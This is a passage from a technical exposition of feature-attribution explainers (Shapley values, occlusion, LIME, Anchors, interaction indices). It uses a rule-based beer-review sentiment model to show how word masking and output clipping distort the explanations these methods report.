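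| "amazing" twice: {"Tastes", first "amazing"} | yes | 4 of 4 | yes |
| "amazing" twice: {"Tastes", second "amazing"} | yes | 3 of 4 | no |

The robust test correctly rejects the artefact in the third row, but it also rejects {"peculiar", "smell"}, because showing "horrible" without "Tastes" changes the score to −1. The subset passes only if it also includes "Tastes". No threshold for the probabilistic test separates the first row from the third. Only the rules show that the model combined "peculiar" with "smell" in the full review and never combined "Tastes" with the second "amazing".

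The Shapley values also only partly fit the robust test. Létoffé and colleagues would give weight only to features in some minimal subset that passes the test. When each word is either visible or hidden, the only such subset in the "horrible" review is {"Tastes", "peculiar", "smell"}. By that standard, "Tastes" should get some weight after all, but "horrible" should get none, and its Shapley value is −0.14.

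Such misleading weights can arise even without a sudden jump like the one in rule 3, where a sentiment word switches from one aspect to another. Létoffé and colleagues also constructed a continuous function with the same fault as their two-feature model, in which the feature that determines the output gets a Shapley value of 0. Their Shapley values average over missing features instead of blanking them out, so this fault is related to the removal artefact but distinct from it.

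### Changing only how words are removed

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explainers, including LIME and SHAP, differ in just three choices: how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarize each feature's influence. A tester could therefore look for the source of the artefact in $m_S$'s explanations by changing one choice at a time and checking whether the artefact goes away.

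Changing the summary doesn't help. Occlusion, for example, gives these drops in score:

| Hidden word | "horrible" review | "amazing" review |
|---|---|---|
| "Tastes" | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| "horrible" or "amazing" | 0 | 0 |
| "peculiar" | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| "smell" | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The taste opinion now gets zero weight, as it should, but the weight on "Tastes" is about three times as large as before. Averaging over many subsets had made the error smaller.

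Another option is to leave the removal as it is and correct the scores afterwards. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) study missingness bias, a systematic shift in a model's predictions when an explainer blanks out part of the input. In one example, a network stops detecting a visible brain tumor once irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out. They fit a simple linear correction to the model's outputs, using a separate one for each share of hidden features if needed, and it often reduced the bias more than retraining the network.

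This type of correction cannot repair $m_S$. Hiding the first two words of "A truly horrible smell" gives a score of −1, which is right. Hiding "Tastes" and "peculiar" in "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" also hides half the words and gives −1, but this time the score is wrong. Any correction that uses only the score and the share of hidden words must treat the two cases alike. Sridhar and colleagues' measure of bias could also miss the problem, because it compares how often the model predicts each class with and without hidden features. In a balanced collection, negative words about taste would lower some smell scores and positive words would raise others, so the overall frequencies might hardly change.

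Replacing the hidden word with something plausible works better. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) proposes averaging the prediction over likely substitutes for a word instead of blanking it out. On a trained sentiment classifier, deleting words in the resulting order of importance lowered the prediction faster than deleting them in the order found by blanking. For $m_S$, suppose that a substitute for "Tastes" names taste or appearance with probability $q$ and is otherwise a neutral word. The average score without "Tastes" is then $-0.3q-(1-q)$, and the effect of hiding it falls from 0.7 to

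$$-0.3-\bigl[-0.3q-(1-q)\bigr]=0.7\,(1-q).$$

At $q=0.9$ the artefact is down to 0.07. It shrinks as the substitutes preserve the sentence's structure more often, and it disappears only if they always preserve it.

Removing whole units avoids the guesswork. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains language models that classify table rows written out as text. Masking single tokens can turn an age of 50 into an age of 0, so the method removes each label together with its value. In a beer review, this would mean hiding "Tastes horrible" or "peculiar smell" as a block. "Peculiar smell" then has a Shapley value of −0.3 and "Tastes horrible" has 0. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", the block about taste gets 1 under $m_T$ and the block about smell gets 0. But ordinary prose doesn't have its units marked as a table does, so the tester has to work out which words belong together. The method also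 doesn't score the words inside a block separately, so it would give "Tastes good, refreshing" a single weight of 0.6.

The simplest control is never to hide an aspect word. In both smell reviews, only "peculiar" and the taste opinion ("horrible" or "amazing") can then be hidden. Each sentiment word stays with its own aspect, so "peculiar" gets −0.3 and the taste opinion gets 0. In the review with two "amazing"s, the first gets 1 under $m_T$ and the second gets 0, and the false subset disappears. The model and the Shapley formula are unchanged, so the earlier errors must come from how the words were removed.

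This control has a cost, which is that "smell" can no longer get any weight, although $m_S$ depends on it. Someone who can edit the rules can avoid this by working out the attachments once, on the full review, and keeping them fixed while any word is hidden. Here are the results for "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell":

| Word | Ordinary hiding | Aspect words always visible | Attachments fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
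| "smell" | −0.29 | not removable | −0.15 |
| "Tastes" | 0.26 | not removable | 0 |
| "horrible" | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| "peculiar" | −0.13 | −0.3 | −0.15 |

With fixed attachments, the score is −0.3 when "peculiar" and "smell" are both visible and 0 otherwise, so the two words share the weight equally. Subtracting this column from the first gives the part of each ordinary Shapley value that comes from re-attachment: 0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 each for "smell" and "horrible", and 0.03 for "peculiar". These parts sum to exactly zero before rounding, so an explainer's weights can pass the usual check of adding up to the prediction even though the weight on "Tastes" is entirely an artefact of re-attachment.

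## What do explainers report for a model that adds up every aspect?

The single-aspect models ignore every opinion except one. The third beer-review model, $m_O$, uses them all. It applies the same five rules to find a score for each aspect, adds the scores and clips the sum to the range from −1 to 1:

$$m_O(x)=\max\bigl(-1,\ \min(1,\ s)\bigr),\qquad s=s_{\text{appearance}}+s_{\text{smell}}+s_{\text{taste}}$$

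Clipping changes a sum above 1 to 1 and a sum below −1 to −1, and leaves anything in between as it is. Camburu and colleagues describe this as thresholding, which here doesn't mean a yes-or-no decision.

The example review is "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." The three aspects score 1, 0.6 and −0.6, so the sum is 1 and clipping doesn't change it. The good smell and the bad taste cancel out because the model adds their opposite scores when it reads the full review. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", the cancelling weights were only artefacts of removing parts of the text. Camburu notes that neither Shapley explainers nor subset explainers can distinguish the two kinds of cancellation.

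### The subset leaves the cancellation out

The paper gives one minimal sufficient subset, {"amazing", "appearance"}. These two words score 1 on their own, but a user who saw only them would conclude that the model had ignored the smell and the taste. No minimal subset could correct that impression, because the four words about smell and taste cancel out, and adding them would make the subset longer without changing the score.

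By the rules, {"amazing", "smell"} and {"amazing", "taste"} are also minimal and sufficient. Both are removal artefacts, because removing the other words re-attaches "amazing" to another aspect. The second is especially misleading because it suggests that the model found an amazing taste in a review that calls the taste bad. Carter and colleagues' search could return any of the three subsets. Once it has hidden "bad", the score stays at 1 as long as "amazing" and one aspect word are visible, so the subset it returns depends on how it breaks ties.

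### The Shapley values, as printed and by the rules

Six words can affect the score, which makes 64 subsets. If no aspect word is visible, the score is 0. Otherwise it depends almost entirely on the sentiment words:

| Sentiment words left visible | Score with at least one aspect word visible |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "amazing" | 1 |
| "good" | 0.6 |
| "bad" | −0.6 |
| "amazing", "good" | 1 |
| "amazing", "bad" | 0.4 |
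| "good", "bad" | 0 |
| all three | 1, or 0.4 if the visible aspect words are "taste" and exactly one other |

Applying the Shapley formula to these scores gives different values from the ones in the paper:

| Word | As printed | By the rules |
|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| "good" | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| "bad" | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| "smell" | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "appearance" | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| "taste" | 0.03 | 0.03 |

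The printed Shapley values can't all be right. Swapping "appearance" and "smell" in any subset leaves its score unchanged, so the two words must have equal values. This time, one wrong score can't explain the error. A mistake in one subset's score would shift the values of all the words in the subset by one amount and those of all the other words by another. It couldn't produce three different shifts, lowering "amazing" by 0.11, raising "good" by 0.07 and leaving "smell" unchanged.

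By the rules, "good" and "bad" have weights of nearly equal size, so the cancellation is easier to see than in the printed values. The aspect words are a problem in both versions. Camburu and colleagues object that "smell" and "appearance" look much more important than "taste", although $m_O$ counts all aspects equally.

The last row of the score table explains the difference. Suppose all three sentiment words are visible, along with "appearance" and "taste", but "smell", the aspect word for "good", is hidden. "Good" then attaches to "appearance", where the stronger "amazing" overrides it, so its 0.6 disappears. Adding "smell" brings it back. "Appearance" also gets credit, because it keeps "amazing" from overriding "good". But hiding "taste" only moves "bad" to "smell", where it still cancels "good".

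The objection needs refining, because a model can treat aspects equally even when they affect a particular review differently. Here the appearance contributes more than the smell. If each sentiment word kept its original aspect and nothing were clipped, "appearance", "smell" and "taste" would get 0.5, 0.3 and −0.3, because each would share the credit for its opinion equally with its sentiment word. The fault is that "smell" and "taste" get 0.15 and 0.03 even though they carry equally strong opinions, and that the weight on "taste" is positive when it should be negative.

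### Separating removal from clipping

Two things could distort the weights, the hiding of aspect words and the clipping. A tester who owns the rules can turn each of them off separately:

| Word | Ordinary hiding, clipped | Ordinary hiding, no final clipping | Aspect words visible, clipped | Aspect words visible, no clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1 |
| "good" | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
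| "bad" | −0.30 | −0.42 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| "appearance" | 0.15 | 0.18 | not removable | not removable |
| "smell" | 0.15 | 0.18 | not removable | not removable |
| "taste" | 0.03 | 0.03 | not removable | not removable |

With the final clipping and the hiding of aspect words both turned off, the weights equal the scores in the rules. Aspect words still get unequal credit when only the clipping is off, so the unequal credit must come from hiding them.

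The effect of clipping is easiest to see in the fourth column, where only three words can be removed. Clipping changes just one subset, "amazing" with "good", whose sum falls from 1.6 to 1. There are six orders in which the three words can be added:

- "Bad" lowers the score by 0.6 in four of them. In the two orders where it comes last, the sum falls from 1.6 to 1 but the output was already 1, so "bad" has no effect. Its average is −0.4.
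- "Good" adds nothing when it comes directly after "amazing" at the start, and 0.6 in the other five orders. Its average is 0.5.
- "Amazing" adds only 0.4 when "good" comes first and "bad" last, and 1 otherwise. Its average is 0.9.

### What saturation does to credit

An output is saturated when it has reached a limit and more evidence of the same kind cannot change it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a small network that adds two inputs and caps the result at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, and the gradient is zero. An explainer that removes one input at a time, or that uses the gradient at that point, therefore gives neither input any credit.

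In the beer review, occlusion gives "bad" a weight of 0, because hiding it raises the sum to 1.6, which is clipped back to the limit of 1. The full review's sum doesn't exceed that limit, so clipping affects only the shortened review that occlusion uses to measure the word's effect. Hiding "good" lowers the score by 0.6. A user would conclude that the model used the good smell but not the bad taste.

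Sarpong and Commey note that methods which follow a path from a baseline reduce this problem, although the result still depends on the path. For $m_O$, one can treat the three opinion scores as numeric inputs and apply Integrated Gradients to the clipped sum. As all three scores grow in proportion from zero, the sum rises from 0 to 1 and never crosses the limit, so the weights are 1, 0.6 and −0.6, the same as without clipping.

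That result depends on the review, because under saturation a word's weight depends on how much other praise the review contains. Without its last clause, the complaint about taste, the review would have a sum of 1.6, and Integrated Gradients would assign no credit after the sum passed 1. The weight of "amazing" would then fall from 1 to 0.625, even though the rule would still give the word a score of 1, and "good" would get 0.375. The Shapley value of "amazing" would also fall, from 0.9 to 0.7 with aspect words visible.

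Shrikumar and colleagues found the same effect in outputs squashed by a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With two inputs of 50 and 0, the first gets a contribution of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, each gets 0.25, so the first input's contribution halves even though the input doubled. They recommend explaining the score before the final squashing step. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) also treats the choice between the scores before and after softmax, the usual last step in a classifier, as important, because softmax can add further saturation.

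For $m_O$, this means explaining $s$ instead of the clipped score. This works well when aspect words stay visible, and the weights become 1, 0.6 and −0.6. With ordinary hiding, the weights on aspect words still contain errors. Explaining $s$ also leaves out the limit, so the explanation can't show why a review with two strong compliments scores no higher than a review with one.

Clipping also weakens Camburu and colleagues' claim that a user who sees both the Shapley values and the minimal sufficient subset can infer the cancellation. Suppose a beer has an amazing appearance, a refreshing smell and a peculiar taste, which score 1, 0.6 and −0.3. The sum is 1.3, so the model returns 1. {"Amazing", "appearance"} is again minimal and sufficient, and with aspect words visible, the Shapley values are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2. A user would see the same subset and the same pattern of signs as before, although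 the last two opinions leave a remainder of 0.3, which clipping hides. The user could tell from the two explanations that some opinions oppose each other, but not whether they cancel.

### Reporting the two sides separately

An explainer could report positive and negative contributions separately. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study this for neural networks in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*. In their example, a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack computes $0.9x_1-x_2$ and replaces negative results with 0. Here $x_1$ records chest pain, and $x_2$ records that the pain gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both inputs are 1, the output and its gradient are 0, so gradient-based explainers treat the two symptoms as irrelevant. On average, 49% of the neurons in the trained networks they examined had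 conflicts between positive and negative contributions that such explainers neglect.

They call one set of features counteractive to another if it at least partly reverses the other's effect, and they measure the size of the conflict by the smaller of the two changes in output. An explainer underreports a conflict if the magnitude of a feature's weight is less than that size. With aspect words visible, "good" and "bad" are in a conflict of size 0.6. The Shapley value of "bad" is −0.4, which underreports the conflict, and occlusion gives a weight of 0, which hides it completely. Their own explainer, CAFE, keeps separate positive and negative scores. A user of $m_O$ would learn more from a report of 1.6 in favour and 0.6 against than from the total of 1.

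*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested explainers on hand-built networks in which some features cancel the effect of others. The mean squared error was 0.055 for a method that samples Shapley values, 0.175 for Integrated Gradients and 0.470 for KernelSHAP, another way of estimating Shapley values. The first and last methods estimate the same values, so the gap between them probably reflects poor estimation more than a difference in what they measure. Lee and colleagues computed the expected weights by replacing inputs with a baseline, which may also favour explainers that do the same. On trained networks, Integrated Gradients' error fell to 0.060, perhaps because training spreads the cancellation over several neurons.

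### Replacing clipping with a cut-off

Many classifiers output only a label. Suppose $m_O$ returned 1 if the sum is above 0 and 0 otherwise. With aspect words visible, every subset containing "amazing" would score 1. "Good" would also score 1 on its own, but "good" with "bad" would score 0, because their sum isn't above 0.

| Word | Clipping | Cut-off | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0.9 | 5/6 | 1 |
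| "good" | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| "bad" | −0.4 | −1/6 | −0.6 |

All three columns sum to 1, and the words have the same signs and ranking in each. "Good" and "bad" are equally strong in the rules, but under the cut-off "good" gets twice as much weight as "bad". "Bad" has an effect only when it joins "good" alone, which happens in one of the six orders. If it comes first, the output is already 0 and can't fall further.

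The cut-off also makes the subset explanation worse. With the aspect words left visible, {"amazing"} and {"good"} are now both minimal and sufficient, even though "good" alone can't keep the output at 1 once "bad" is visible. Occlusion attributes the output entirely to "amazing", because hiding either of the other two words leaves the output at 1.

*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) presents a similar case in a trained image classifier, where two patches of an image contribute equally and either is enough for the prediction. An explainer that searches for the smallest sufficient region tends to select only one patch. Most other explainers highlight both, but the paper cautions against fully crediting them for this, since some also highlight features that have no effect. Tests of whether an explainer finds both "amazing" and "good" should therefore include neutral words such as "beer".

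### Could interactions between words convey the rule?

A list of word weights cannot show that the effect of one word depends on another. Interaction explanations add a weight for each pair of words, or for larger groups. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define one that extends the Shapley values. In the version for pairs, a single word gets the score it produces alone, relative to the empty text. A pair gets an average of

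$$\delta_{ij}(T)=m(T\cup\{i,j\})-m(T\cup\{i\})-m(T\cup\{j\})+m(T)$$

over the sets $T$ of other words. This is the part of the pair's joint effect that adding up their separate effects doesn't explain. For $n$ words, the average is

$$I_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T}\frac{\delta_{ij}(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

and all the weights together sum to the prediction. For the clipped model with aspect words visible, the interaction between "amazing" and "good" is

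$$\tfrac23\Bigl[(1-1-0.6+0)+\tfrac12(1-0.4-0-0.6)\Bigr]=-0.4.$$

The single words get 1, 0.6 and −0.6, their scores in the rules, and each of the other two pairs gets 0.2. The −0.4 arises because the upper limit makes two compliments together worth less than their sum. Dhamdhere and colleagues found a comparable negative interaction in a trained sentiment model, on a sentence praising "excellent" singers and a "good-looking diva". They also found a large positive interaction in a sentence saying that fans "won't be disappointed", as expected for a negation.

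The 0.2 between "good" and "bad" is part of a three-word effect, because "bad" removes the surplus that "amazing" and "good" create together. It is easy to misread as the cancellation between "good" and "bad", which shows up in their single-word weights of 0.6 and −0.6. Cancellation in a sum isn't an interaction, and without clipping every pair would get 0. If the explanation also includes a term for all three words, that term gets 0.6, "amazing" with "good" gets −0.6, and the other pairs get 0.

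For the cut-off model, "amazing" and "good" get 1 each, "bad" gets 0, and the pair "good" and "bad" gets −2/3. The cancellation does appear as an interaction here, because this model cannot represent a negative sum. Dhamdhere and colleagues use majority voting as an extreme case. With three voters, each voter gets 0 and each pair gets 1/3, which correctly shows that no one can win alone. Ordinary Shapley values would give each voter 1/3, just as they would for a model that adds 1/3 for each voter independently.

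These calculations keep the aspect words visible. If they can be hidden, all single words score 0 alone, and the pairs have to show which opinion belongs to which aspect. The results depend heavily on how the tester removes words:

| Pair | Ordinary hiding | Attachments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| "amazing" and "appearance" | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| "amazing" and "smell" | 0.48 | −0.06 |
| "amazing" and "taste" | 0.42 | 0.04 |
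| "good" and "smell" | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| "good" and "appearance" | 0.28 | −0.06 |
| "bad" and "taste" | −0.32 | −0.56 |
| "bad" and "smell" | −0.26 | 0.04 |

With ordinary hiding, "good" interacts as strongly with "appearance" as with "smell", so a user can't tell which of them the word describes. With attachments fixed, the three pairs that express real opinions stand out, and the interactions for the other 12 pairs are all within 0.06 of zero.

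To convey the rule for this review, an explainer would have to report which words form an opinion, what each opinion contributes, including the ones that cancel, and where the limit takes effect. Interactions of every size do this in five terms when each opinion stays attached to the same aspect as words are removed. "Amazing appearance" gets 1, "good smell" 0.6 and "bad taste" −0.6. The four words of the two compliments get −0.6 for the limit, and all six words together get 0.6, because the complaint brings the sum back to the limit. With ordinary hiding, 35 of the 63 possible terms are nonzero. So interactions can express what $m_O$ does, but only if the removal method preserves these attachments. Even then, we can't learn the lower limit or the scores of words outside the review from one review alone.

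Finding interactions in longer texts takes a lot of computation because the number of word groups grows rapidly with the number of words. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) considers only pairs for this reason. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that existing tools for interactions handle only about 20 features. Their method handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and choosing which words to mask so that it can identify those few. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the method finds the joint effect of "never" and "fails", while ordinary explainers give each word a separate positive weight.

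Kang and colleagues measured how well each explanation predicts the model's output when random parts of the input are masked. On long inputs, their explanations did up to 20% better than those that only give weights to single features. This is evidence that interactions matter in trained language models, but the test uses the same kind of masking as the explainer, so an explanation could also score well by accurately describing artefacts of the masking. They acknowledge that the method can fail when many interactions matter, and that reading through the interactions by hand can be slow.

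## What does LIME report for rule-based text classifiers?

Scoring every subset of words is practical only for short texts, so LIME scores a random sample of subsets and summarizes the results with one weight per word. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) works out which weights LIME produces for simple rules.

### The algorithm

For a text with $d$ distinct words, the default version of LIME works as follows:

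1. Draw a number $s$ from 1 to $d$, all equally likely. Pick $s$ distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each. Set $z_j=1$ if word $j$ is still there and $z_j=0$ if it is gone.
2. Ask the target model for the score of the altered copy.
3. Give the copy a weight that falls as more words disappear:
$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, then fit a linear model $\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j z_j$ to the scores. Copies with a larger $\pi$ count for more, and a small penalty discourages large coefficients.
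5. Report the coefficients $\beta_j$ as the words' weights, usually only the largest few.

The bandwidth $\nu$ controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from the original text. At the default of 0.25, a copy missing half its words has a weight of 0.50, and one missing three quarters has a weight of 0.14.

### The weights in closed form

With enough copies, the random variation averages out and the coefficients settle at fixed values. Mardaoui and Garreau derived an exact formula for these values, which covers any text length and bandwidth. For a long text and a large bandwidth, it simplifies to

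$$\beta_j\approx 3\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[m(x)\mid j\text{ kept}]-\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[m(x)\mid k\text{ kept}]\Bigr)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the target model's score for an altered copy $x$, and $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot\mid j\text{ kept}]$ is the average over copies that still contain word $j$. A word therefore gets a large weight if copies containing it score well above the typical level.

Consider a rule that returns 1 if the text contains all of $p$ particular words and 0 otherwise. Written as a product, it is $\prod_{j\in J}z_j$, where $J$ is the set of those words. In a long text, the chance that $p$ given words all survive the deletions is about $1/(p+1)$, and a single word survives half the time. The average score is therefore $2/(p+1)$ when a word in the rule is kept and $2/(p+2)$ when some other word is kept. Most words in a long text are not in the rule, so the typical level is also about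 $2/(p+2)$, which gives

$$\beta_j\approx\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}\ \text{ for words in the rule,}\qquad \beta_j\approx 0\ \text{ for all others.}$$

LIME assigns a weight of 1 to the word in a one-word rule, 0.5 to each word in a two-word rule, and 0.3 to each word in a three-word rule.

More complicated rules follow from these, because LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau's main example is a small decision tree applied to a Yelp review. It returns 1 if the review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "Everything". With $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ for the three words, the rule is

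$$z_1+(1-z_1)z_2z_3=z_1+z_2z_3-z_1z_2z_3$$

and the weights add up term by term:

| Term | "food" | "about" | "Everything" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $z_2z_3$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $-z_1z_2z_3$ | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The Shapley values for this rule are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the two methods nearly agree. But LIME's weights sum to 1.1, while the score rises by only 1 from the empty text to the full review. These totals can differ because LIME's least-squares fit doesn't have to match the score exactly on either text.

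Mardaoui and Garreau also analyse a linear model, $\sum_j\lambda_j\phi_j$, where $\lambda_j$ is the model's coefficient for word $j$ and $\phi_j$ is the word's TF-IDF value. TF-IDF is a common way of turning a text into numbers, in which frequent words count more if few other documents contain them:

$$\phi_j=\frac{c_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k c_k^2v_k^2}},\qquad v_j=\log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1$$

Here $c_j$ is how often the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $N_j$ is the number that contain the word. For long texts in which no word dominates, LIME's weight is approximately $1.36\,\lambda_j\phi_j$, with $\phi_j$ computed from the original text. The factor exceeds 1 because deleting words shrinks the denominator, which raises the values of the remaining words. The factor is the same for every word, so the weights stay approximately proportional to $\lambda_j\phi_j$.

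### How well the formulas hold in practice

Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times per setting on Yelp reviews, and LIME's coefficients closely matched the predicted values for both the tree and a linear model. They changed only one default, turning off the step that selects which words to report.

For the tree, bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35 changed the weights slightly but not their order. For the linear model, the approximation overstated the weights at 0.05, as expected, because the formula assumes a large bandwidth. In another experiment, the weight of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The researchers know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, so a user cannot tell which sign to believe.

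With 50 copies instead of 5,000, the explanations varied greatly from run to run. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients converge, but the number of copies that guarantees this grows with $e^{10/\nu^2}$. At the default bandwidth, that factor alone is above $10^{69}$, so the evidence that 5,000 copies are enough comes from the experiments.

LIME gives large weights to the words in a simple presence rule and weights near zero to the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues reported a similar result in the original LIME paper. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of those words on average. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. But the experiment measured recall, which doesn't penalize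 an explanation for including extra words, and it didn't check the sizes of the weights.

The result weakens when a rule requires many words at once. For ten words, the formula for products gives each a weight of only about 0.05, which random variation between runs could easily hide.

### Words that are not in the text

LIME only deletes words, so it never tests the effect of adding one. Suppose a model returns 1 if a review contains "good" and does not contain "not". For "The movie was good", no altered copy contains "not", so the model gives the same score on every copy as a model that checks only for "good". LIME therefore gives both models the same explanation, a weight of 1 for "good" and 0 for every other word.

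If a long review contains both words, the rule is $z_{\text{good}}-z_{\text{good}}z_{\text{not}}$, and LIME correctly gives "good" a weight of 0.5 and "not" a weight of −0.5. The problem arises only when the word is absent.

A model that returns 1 unless the review contains "bad" is a more extreme case. For "The movie was good", it returns 1 whichever words LIME deletes, so every weight is 0. Shapley values computed by hiding words are also all 0, and the minimal sufficient subset is empty. LIME therefore misses the rule because it only deletes words, not because it fits a linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for images: showing and hiding patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

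### LIME on the smell model

The single-aspect model $m_S$, which Camburu and colleagues designed to score only the smell of a beer, returns −0.3 for "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell". The text has four words and therefore 16 maskings, including the full and the empty text. If they all count equally, each coefficient in a linear fit is the average score with the word visible minus the average score with it hidden. The eight scores with "Tastes" visible sum to −0.6 and the eight with it hidden sum to −2.3, so its coefficient is

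$$\frac{-0.6}{8}-\frac{-2.3}{8}\approx 0.21.$$

LIME's own sampling differs because it first draws the number of deletions. In a four-word text, it deletes every word in a quarter of the copies. Each masking that leaves one or three words visible has a probability of 1/16, and each masking that leaves two visible has a probability of 1/24. Step 1 never produces the full text. The documentation of the official LIME package describes the original text as the first sample, but one copy in 5,000 makes almost no difference here. The bandwidth then gives more weight to copies with few deletions.

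The table assumes that a deleted word leaves a gap, as the rules of $m_S$ require:

| Word | Shapley value | All 16 maskings equal | LIME's sampling, very large bandwidth | LIME's sampling, default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "smell" | −0.29 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.44 |
| "Tastes" | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| "horrible" | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| "peculiar" | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.24 |

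All four columns contain the removal artefact, a clearly positive weight on "Tastes". The default bandwidth makes this worse because copies with a single deletion carry more than half of the total weight. Occlusion, which uses only such copies, gave "Tastes" 0.7. The closest copies include the one that $m_S$ gets most wrong, even though staying close to the original text is meant to make LIME's explanation more faithful.

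Other implementations sample differently. Interpreto's *LIME*, a newer version for language models, uses a perturbation probability of 0.5 by default. If it applies this to each word independently, all 16 maskings of a four-word text are equally likely before it weights them by closeness to the original.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing this to the user. The official package returns $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the linear model accounts for. With all 16 maskings weighted equally, $R^2$ is 0.54 for $m_S$. If the rules keep each sentiment word attached to its original aspect, the artefact disappears, but $R^2$ rises only to 0.67 because the score depends on "peculiar" and "smell" appearing together. A poor fit shows that words interact, but not whether the interaction is part of the rule or a result of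 the deletions.

If the tester never deletes the aspect words, LIME's linear fit becomes exact, and its weights equal the Shapley values computed under the same restriction, whatever the bandwidth.

### Proofs about Anchors

Anchors, a later explainer by the inventors of LIME, returns a short set of words instead of weights. It makes copies of the text that keep a candidate set $A$ in place and replace each remaining word with a placeholder with probability ½. The precision of $A$ is the share of these copies that get the original label, and Anchors looks for the smallest set with a precision of at least 0.95. This criterion is a form of the probabilistic sufficiency described earlier.

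Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, prove that an exhaustive version of Anchors, which checks every candidate set of words, never selects a word that the model ignores. This guarantee doesn't hold for the actual software, which uses a faster, approximate search. In 100 runs on a logistic model that gave the word "indie" a coefficient of zero, "indie" appeared in four anchors.

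Repeating a word can provably remove it from an Anchors explanation. Suppose a rule requires both "very" and "good", and "very" occurs $c$ times. Anchors replaces each occurrence independently, so the set {"good"} has precision $1-2^{-c}$, the probability that at least one "very" remains. With four occurrences the precision is 0.9375, which is too low, so the anchor has to include "very". With five it is 0.969, and the anchor no longer includes it. The software showed the same change in most runs.

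The shorter anchor is correct by the method's definition, but a user could easily conclude that the model ignores "very". LIME avoids this by deleting all occurrences of a word together, but this means it can't weight them separately. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", LIME gives the two "amazing"s a single weight, although only the first describes the taste.

For linear classifiers on long texts, Lopardo and colleagues show that Anchors approximately adds words in order of $\lambda_jv_j$, each word's coefficient times its rarity weight, until the precision is high enough. How often a word occurs doesn't affect this order, whereas LIME's weight for a linear model grows with the number of occurrences. In tests on logistic models, the overlap between the actual anchors and the predicted words (shared words divided by all words in either set) averaged 0.69 on restaurant reviews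 and 0.32 on longer film reviews. The overlap was higher for reviews that the model classified less confidently. When the model is very confident, many sets of words pass the precision test, and the software picks among them more or less at random.

*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) applied LIME and Anchors to a rule of the same form as the "food" tree. The rule returns 1 if a review contains "good" or contains both "not" and "bad". When a review contained all three words, LIME gave weight to each of them. Anchors returned only "good", the same explanation it gave for a model that checks only for "good".

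They conclude that LIME is better than Anchors at finding the most important words in logistic models. But they score both methods against a ranking of words by $\lambda_j\phi_j$, which LIME's weights approximate for linear models. Anchors has a different aim, so its low scores, from 0.22 to 0.67 depending on the dataset, mostly reflect that difference.

### From word rules to attention

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) extends the analysis of LIME from word rules to a small neural network with one attention layer. The layer gives each word a non-negative attention weight $\alpha_t$ and uses these weights to take a weighted average of the words' value vectors $v_t$. A final linear layer $W$ turns this average into a score. Some researchers use the attention weights themselves as explanations.

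For long texts without repeated words, and with a single set of attention weights, LIME's weight for the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac32\,W\bigl(\alpha_tv_t-\alpha_{h,t}v_{h,t}\bigr)$$

where $h$ marks the corresponding quantities for the placeholder that replaces deleted words. LIME therefore takes into account what the network does with a word after attending to it. If $Wv_t=0$, the word's attention weight has no effect on the score through this term or on $\beta_t$, however large it is. An explanation based on attention alone would still highlight the word, and it could never show that a word counts against the prediction.

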